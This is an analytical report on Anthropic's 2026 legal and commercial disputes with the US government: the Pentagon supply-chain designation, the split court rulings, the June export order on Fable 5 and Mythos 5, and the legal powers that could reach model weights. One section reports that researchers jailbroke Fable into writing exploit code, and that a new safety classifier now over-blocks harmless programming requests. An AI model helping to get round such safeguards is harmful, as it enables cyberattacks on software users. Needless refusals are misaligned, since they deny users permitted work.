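The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. They doubted that the loss would be as large as the company feared, since Amodei had said that the designation would not affect most customers, and some evidence suggested that the refusal had attracted new ones. They also found no sign that the company had stopped expressing its views. They weighed the likely financial harm against the difficulty of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier "in the middle of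 a significant ongoing military conflict". They noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates, and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. They concluded that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than avoiding judicial interference in how the military obtained AI.

This reasoning favors the government whenever a company challenges a wartime security decision, because the company's losses will nearly always seem minor compared with a war. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, and they told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

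### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

On August 27 Lin granted summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She called the government's record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

#### Retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

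It argued that the refusal, not the publicity, had caused the designation, because Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years and officials acted only when he rejected their terms. Lin replied that Anthropic had kept the same two limits throughout its work with the Pentagon without anyone calling it a risk. She also stressed that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement.

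The dates are weaker evidence than Lin suggested. Hegseth had announced both the deadline and the penalty on February 24, two days before the statement, so the refusal alone could also explain the action on February 27. Lin had better evidence in the government's own words. Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's use of the talks for "public relations" and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The ban also extended to agencies and businesses with no connection to national security, which makes more sense as a punishment than as a precaution.

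Courts apply a more lenient test to the government when it acts as an employer or a customer, because it has to get its work done. Lin held that this test did not apply, since telling private companies to avoid one another goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

#### A fair hearing

The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something a person or company has a legal right to. Anthropic had no right to a contract, but it did have a right to compete for one, and officials had taken that right away while publicly calling the company a danger. Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company without adequate notice. A hearing would probably have been useful, because the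 Pentagon's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected in a letter.

#### The statute and the procedure

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She wrote that the statute is aimed at covert acts and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded this but argued that he could not have meant the order as written.

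The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well:

- Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He said so, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.
- He had to explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered. His letters to the committees did not.
- The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who wrote the assessment, was the under secretary for research and engineering, and he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

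She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Officials had written the justification after announcing the decision, and two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael had said a deal was close. In April the White House had also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

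Lin separately found that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had unlawfully imposed sanctions by cutting off Claude. She rejected the same claim against five others, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

#### The claim that failed

Anthropic lost its argument that President Trump had no power to issue his directive. It mentioned several procurement statutes in passing, but the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds his statutory powers does not automatically violate the Constitution. Judge Lin said Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. She still barred agencies from carrying out the directive because it was retaliatory. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could order all agencies to drop a supplier for reasons unrelated to its speech.

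The judge refused to suspend her permanent injunction even for a week, noting that the government had complied with the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

### Why it lost in Washington

At the May 19 hearing, D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 they upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

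Anthropic argued that Congress aimed § 4713, like the older statute, at hostile states and other bad actors, not at an American company with no foreign ties. The majority looked instead at the ordinary meaning of the verbs. As CCIA summarizes the opinion, "manipulate" means only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" means only "to decline to grant or allow". Neither word implies a bad motive or secrecy, and Katsas wrote that the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that controls how its software works to disallow certain uses is manipulating it to deny them.

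The text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that it knew how to require malice when it wanted to. But courts also interpret a general word by the words around it, and one that follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" does not naturally cover a license agreement.

Henderson agreed, drawing on the same rules of interpretation and the law's history to conclude that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she added, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Software companies routinely restrict how customers may use their products, so by her reasoning the definition would cover a great many of them, and only the secretary's restraint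 would protect them.

The phrase "willing and able" is hard to reconcile with the evidence in San Francisco, where nobody disputed that Anthropic could not enforce its limits on a deployed model. But Anthropic decides how to train each new version, and the April order had already mentioned Claude's built-in safeguards. If training counts as control, a lab that trains its model to refuse certain requests is more exposed under § 4713 than one that only writes the same limits into a contract.

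The majority also said that judges owe "more deference" to the Pentagon in cases involving national security assessments. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. It also accepted that the matter was urgent enough for him to act immediately. On free speech, the court held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

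Differences between the statutes explain only part of the conflict with Lin's ruling. Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" and Katsas held that it could "manipulate" software, and they could both be right. But both courts also considered why Hegseth made his March 3 determination, and they gave incompatible answers. Lin was reviewing a wider set of actions, including the ban on commercial dealings, which nobody in the government defended. Katsas was reviewing a narrower measure that was much closer to an ordinary decision not to buy something, and therefore easier to see as a response to the contract dispute.

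### The rehearing petition and what is still in force

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's decision and with earlier precedent. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request along with former security officials and Catholic theologians, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

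In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had said what threats it had in mind. As of November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a firm prediction, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions.

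The two rulings leave the government's measures as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from Pentagon work under § 4713 | In force. Contractors may not use Claude on work for the Pentagon but may use it for other customers. |
| Designation under § 3252 | Set aside by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Set aside by Lin; the government concedes that no statute authorized it |
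| Trump's directive to all federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out, but they may still drop Claude for lawful reasons |

Anthropic has therefore kept its right to compete for civilian government work but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It may still lose that right. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the government can now cite that ruling when it asks the Ninth Circuit to overturn the injunction.

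## Anthropic in 2026: customers, politics and the export order

Anthropic's main commercial worry was that businesses with little or no military work would drop Claude to stay on good terms with the government. Losing its agreement with the Pentagon was a smaller concern, because the agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

### Customers after the designation

Some customers reacted within weeks. More than one hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Investors raised similar concerns. Defense contractors that had built Claude into their government work began reviewing how much they relied on it, and many looked for ways to stop. One partner that had a multimillion-dollar annual contract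 with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was not part of the dispute.

This is better evidence than an opinion poll, but an inquiry doesn't necessarily lead to a cancellation. The partner that switched models for one contract may have kept using Claude for its other work.

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it expected its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon to fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars." Nobody can check this forecast against actual results, because Lin's injunction blocked most of the measures within a month.

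The forecast was more plausible than the size of the Pentagon agreement suggests. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and all three also sell to the military. Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic was commercially by far the most dangerous of the measures, because if the three companies had obeyed it literally, Anthropic would have lost its main sales channel and much of its computing capacity.

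### Revenue and investment

Anthropic grew extremely fast in 2026. Companies often describe such growth with annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year. The figures below come from Particle News and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| February 2026, the month of the refusal | About $14 billion |
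| Around the start of June 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026, after the export order described below | More than $65 billion |

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, gave firmer numbers. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure for the same months of 2025. Operating margin, by the company's adjusted measure, improved from minus 13 percent in the first quarter to 19 percent in the second, the first full quarter after the refusal. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into its shares.

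These figures show that the dispute did not cripple Anthropic, but they don't rule out that it cost the company money. Suppose Anthropic lost $3 billion in sales over those six months because of the dispute. Without that loss, revenue would have been $19.3 billion, or about 16 times the previous year's figure instead of 13.5, and an outsider could not have detected the difference. Demand was also straining Anthropic's supply of computing power, according to Particle News, so when one customer left, the company may have sold the capacity to another.

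The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers. But the company announced a much stronger model, Mythos, that same month, and its revenue totals do not separate customers who admired the refusal from those who wanted better software.

Investors continued to back Anthropic despite the dispute, putting in $65 billion in May at a valuation of about $965 billion. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, as Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. Press reports in October had mentioned a target of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The dispute might explain part of the gap, but investors had many other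 risks to consider, and that range was never an official price.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the February measures could still cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said that the fight could damage its reputation however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protections in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that customers were leaving.

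### Agencies leave, and some return

When Apple refused the FBI in 2016, it faced speeches, a boycott call and a bill that failed. Anthropic began losing government business on February 27, 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, had agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches. It now suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. Over the following days, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make sure nobody could see or use Claude.

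The withdrawal did not last everywhere. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos to find and fix software weaknesses. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. Around mid-April, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

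Lin's injunction allowed most agencies to return but did not require them to. Those that returned presumably wanted a model unusually good at finding security flaws. A lab whose product competitors could easily match might have waited much longer for its customers to come back.

### OpenAI's deal and the reaction in the industry

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. The military therefore still had a leading supplier, and Anthropic's refusal had given its main rival an opening.

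Amodei's emails to the Pentagon were courteous, but he angrily attacked the agreement in a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published in early March. He called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and much of their messaging "just straight up lies". He also said the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had favored regulating AI. The government later cited the memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin found no sign that officials had known about it when Hegseth signed the designation on March 3.

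Many employees of Anthropic's competitors sided with it against the government. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. They had some reason to fear the precedent, since their own employers also set rules for how customers may use AI.

Trade associations for government contractors also filed a brief, which is more useful as evidence of the harm to businesses. They described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who did not know whether they could still deliver work that Claude had helped to produce. Some members had to redesign what they sold to keep their Pentagon contracts. The associations mainly objected that the government had imposed all this without findings or a process, and could do the same to their members.

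### The order of June 12

In June Anthropic received a different kind of demand, and this time it complied. On June 9 it had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

Politico reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted, as Bove (2026) recounted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not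 explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The order also covered foreigners living in America, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

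Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company disagreed with the order but would obey it. This was consistent with its refusal in February, because Hegseth had demanded a contract change, which a supplier is ordinarily free to decline, whereas Lutnick had issued an order backed by criminal penalties. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but it did not think this order met that standard.

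The two episodes are only partly comparable, because the government wanted fewer people to use the model when it sent Lutnick's letter. The letter was not an access demand, since the government did not ask for a copy of the model or for freer use of it. Anthropic's compliance in June is therefore weak evidence of how the company would respond to an order to hand something over.

### Whether using a model is an export

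Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

He relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

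The regulation fits the order badly because it concerns the spies of a few hostile states, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of America's allies.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But people who use Fable type questions and receive answers without ever seeing the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and the advice was still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access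 Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power, though legislators sometimes write bills to confirm existing powers.

The government's best reply would be to point to distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access can transfer some of the technology without anyone seeing the weights. Anthropic had often complained that Chinese companies did this to its models. The Harvard essay answered by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules exempt compiled programs from deemed exports. This is a fair reading of the existing rules, but it is less persuasive as policy because distillation may give a rival much more for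 its effort than reconstructing code does.

The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers might help develop.

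Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House were also uneasy about the order, and wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

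### Two accounts of the danger

The administration said it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Its concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic did not deny that the method worked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses when Anthropic gave them the same problems. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much weaker model. If so, attackers who lost access to Fable could easily get the same help elsewhere.

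The comparison answers the limited case the government had made, but Anthropic was testing its own product while its newest models were off the market. The results also cover only the weaknesses in Amazon's report. They show that those weaknesses were easy to find, but don't show whether the same trick would have worked on harder ones. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that somebody eventually would. The government could have strengthened its case by publishing a technical assessment. Anthropic said officials had initially given it only verbal evidence.

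Lutnick's order came less than four months after the dispute with the Pentagon, and the evidence is mixed on whether it was another punishment. The warning came from Amazon rather than a hostile official, and in the same month the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. But Anthropic received an order with penalties, not a request. If Politico's account is right, this may be because Anthropic had already turned down a request. The order would then be a response to that refusal, but not necessarily to the earlier one in the Pentagon dispute.

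### The terms on which access returned

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, Tech Policy Press reported. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, so parts of the government were again among Anthropic's users. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable became available again the next day.

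Anthropic had to change its product first. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks paying customers' harmless requests more often, particularly in routine programming.

Anthropic also made broader promises:

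- Government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a wide release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and set aside a significant amount of computing power for the work.
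- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all leading AI companies.

Some of this was an extension of work Anthropic had already been doing for nearly two years, and none of it concerned the two uses the company had refused to allow in February. But officials now learn about new models earlier and have more influence over when the company releases them. They gained this through an order of doubtful legality that was in force for less than three weeks and that no judge had ruled on.

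### What foreign customers learned

Anthropic's refusal in February did not interrupt Claude for ordinary customers, but when the company complied with the export order in June, they all lost access to its newest models for more than two weeks. Foreign customers had the most reason to worry because the order was meant to exclude them. American organizations began to regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26, but on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners.

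European buyers of American cloud services already feared that Washington might cut them off. The order showed that Washington could cut off access to an AI model in an evening, even if the supplier had not breached its contract. Anthropic had to comply long before any judge could have heard a challenge. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model and to work out which employees were foreign nationals. That is expensive for any international business, and it gives a company with staff in many countries a reason to prefer a supplier outside American control.

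According to Fortune (2026), cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum thought foreign customers might drift toward models made in their own countries. He also expected the government to repeat its intervention. Bloomberg Law reported in *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) that developers and customers were worried about further intervention.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was higher in July than at the start of June, so the totals show no sign that many customers left. But these totals combine American and foreign sales, and a large company needs months to replace a supplier built into its products. Anthropic considered the risk of losing customers serious enough to tell investors that similar orders could follow.

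### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic joined other companies in a voluntary AI accord with the White House, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit and two weeks before asking for a rehearing. The company and the administration evidently treated the Pentagon dispute as one part of a larger relationship. Both had reason to, since agencies wanted Anthropic's models and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors who knew that the government could switch off its best products.

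The accord did not lift the Pentagon designation, and Anthropic's October prospectus still listed the conflict among the threats to its business. The voluntary accord gave the company much less protection than the binding rules it had asked for in June, which would have applied equally to every leading developer.

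## Legal powers that could reach model weights

Neither the Pentagon, which in February 2026 wanted freer use of Claude, nor the Commerce Department, which in June wanted fewer people to use it, asked Anthropic for a copy of the model. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of the US government ordering a lab to hand over its weights.

The closest thing to a government demand for model weights is officials' request that Meta share its AI models for review, which Moon reported in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (2026). Such a review does not necessarily give the government a copy, because a reviewer can test a model through an account or on the developer's own computers.

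So far officials have mostly asked for cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing and sharing frontier models, and Just Security noted that it cites no statute that could force labs to take part. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the text was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asks labs for copies. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has threatened to use export controls and other executive measures against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The government could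 also have made a classified or gagged demand without the public learning of it.

To compel a lab, the government would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Power | Main uses | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant or subpoena | Evidence of crimes | Contempt; under a warrant, officers can also seize the item themselves |
| All Writs Act order | Help in carrying out another court order | Contempt |
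| Foreign-intelligence directive | Communications of foreigners abroad | Contempt, in a secret court |
| Defense Production Act | Military supplies, pandemic goods, industry reports | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison under the act itself; contempt if a court orders compliance |
| Emergency economic powers | Sanctions | Civil fines; for willful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
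| Taking property with compensation | Mostly land; some businesses in wartime | Depends on the statute that authorizes the taking |

### Evidence of a crime

A warrant or a grand jury subpoena could cover weights if the model were evidence of a crime or a tool used to commit one. For example, prosecutors might suspect a lab of lying to investors about what its model can do, or of secretly sending the model to a sanctioned country. The Stored Communications Act is less useful to them because it concerns customers' messages and records, not the provider's own property.

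The lab's best response would be to offer an inspection. Judges can narrow a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive, and in civil lawsuits they often have experts examine source code on a computer the owner controls. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's side search training data on machines OpenAI provided. Investigators could test a model the same way, without taking it.

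The lab could also object to any use beyond the warrant's purpose, since a warrant for evidence of fraud does not entitle the army to run the model. But once officials had the weights, the lab would have to rely on them to stay within the warrant, as Lavabit's users did after the FBI got the encryption keys.

The All Writs Act adds little, because it only helps a court carry out an order it already has the power to make. It could not entitle the government to a lab's weights if no other law did. But a judge who had validly ordered a lab to produce its weights could use the act to order the lab to decrypt them. The *New York Telephone* factors would then favor the government, since a lab is closely connected to its own model and may be the only one able to open the file.

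### Foreign-intelligence directives

Under Section 702, the government could direct a provider to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The foreign-intelligence courts ruled that one company, reportedly a data-center operator, fell outside the definition of a provider. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in that case.

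The change probably matters more to the companies that house an AI lab's computers than to the lab itself, which may well have counted as a provider already if it runs a chatbot. Section 702 does not seem to allow an order to surrender model weights, although an unsigned Longterm Wiki page, *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, lists them among the things it reaches. A directive has to help collect a foreign target's communications, and weights are not anyone's communications. The government could argue that it needed the model to understand a target's chats, but the lab could supply the chats instead.

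The lab has a good defense but would have to make it in a secret court, perhaps against evidence its lawyers could not read. Section 702 expired in June 2026, so the lab could also object to any new directive while the law remains lapsed.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the most likely basis for a demand for weights, because it is meant to supply the government with products it needs for national defense. According to Lawfare, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February but apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain designation, so no court has ruled on how the act applies to an AI model.

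The least controversial power in Title I of the Defense Production Act moves the government's orders ahead of other customers', and agencies regularly use it to buy software, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). If the Pentagon used this power on an AI lab, it would get faster access to the same service everyone else buys.

The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. But it has rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper on the Defense Production Act and AI that James Baker, a former military appeals judge, wrote for Georgetown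 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

#### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA have said that it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of vast powers drawn from ambiguous laws, as when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. But they also let the department override that exception, so it is weak protection against an administration determined to get the item.

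They also disagree about what counts as a new product. In February the government could have argued that Claude without Anthropic's two contractual limits was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that the limits were part of the service and that it offered no version without them. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the act, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power somewhat favored the government. He thought an order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product.

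Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California supports a narrower description, that Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. If that is right, the government's legal position was stronger than the lawyers' account suggests.

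#### Applying the act to weights

A demand for weights differs from both demands that lawyers discussed in February. The weights already exist, so the lab would not have to make anything. The act's definition of "materials" is also broad enough to include products and the technical information that goes with them. But a lab that has sold only answers from its own servers could argue that a permanent copy of its weights is a product it does not supply.

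A lab that has delivered models to run on government or contractors' computers, as Anthropic has, would find this harder to argue. Officials could say they wanted the same file with fewer conditions. A lab might therefore weaken its later legal argument by agreeing to an ordinary defense contract.

The lab has a better argument from the act's history. The original act had a separate title that let the president requisition property, and Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. If Title I already allowed the president to take whatever he needed, the requisition title would have been largely unnecessary. The government would reply that it was buying a copy and leaving the original with its owner. That distinction is fair for a license to use software, but less fair for a file whose value depends on nobody else having it.

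The lab could also question whether the government needed a copy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Access to the model on a secure server might meet those needs. But the statute requires these findings for controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and officials could argue that requiring one copy for the Pentagon is not such a control.

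Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expected a lab to obey under protest, because refusing carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. This would work reasonably well in a dispute over contract terms, which a judge can restore later. But a lab that had handed over its weights could not easily check that officials had deleted every copy, even if a judge ordered them to, so it would need the restraining order before the transfer.

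#### The power to gather information

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government require reports and inspect a company's records and property to administer the act. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, who held their model weights, and how they protected those weights. His order did not require companies to hand over the weights themselves, and the government has since rescinded it.

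Officials could stretch "inspect" to cover testing a model on the lab's premises. But keeping a copy for military operations would go well beyond gathering information, so the lab would have strong grounds to object.

#### Expiry and reform

Title I and most of Title VII of the Defense Production Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. The latest extension, which moved the expiration date from September 30, is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). It was part of a stopgap funding measure that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress let the act lapse in October and November 2025, so it could lapse again, but a lab could not rely on a lapse for long.

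A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act for five years and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters or public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could narrow the president's discretion, although he declares national emergencies himself. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo planned an amendment aimed more directly at the Anthropic dispute, part of a Democratic effort to stop agencies from punishing AI companies over disagreements.

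### Emergency economic powers

The Center for American Progress suggested in 2024 that a president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to deal with AI. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

An American lab would answer that its weights belong to an American company. The government might argue that the lab's foreign shareholders or customers have an interest in the weights, and courts have interpreted "interest" broadly. But the act's ordinary powers are to freeze property and control transactions. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners whom the president links to either. The act is therefore a much better basis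 for ordering a lab to stop sending weights abroad than for ordering it to give the government a copy.

### Taking the weights and paying for them

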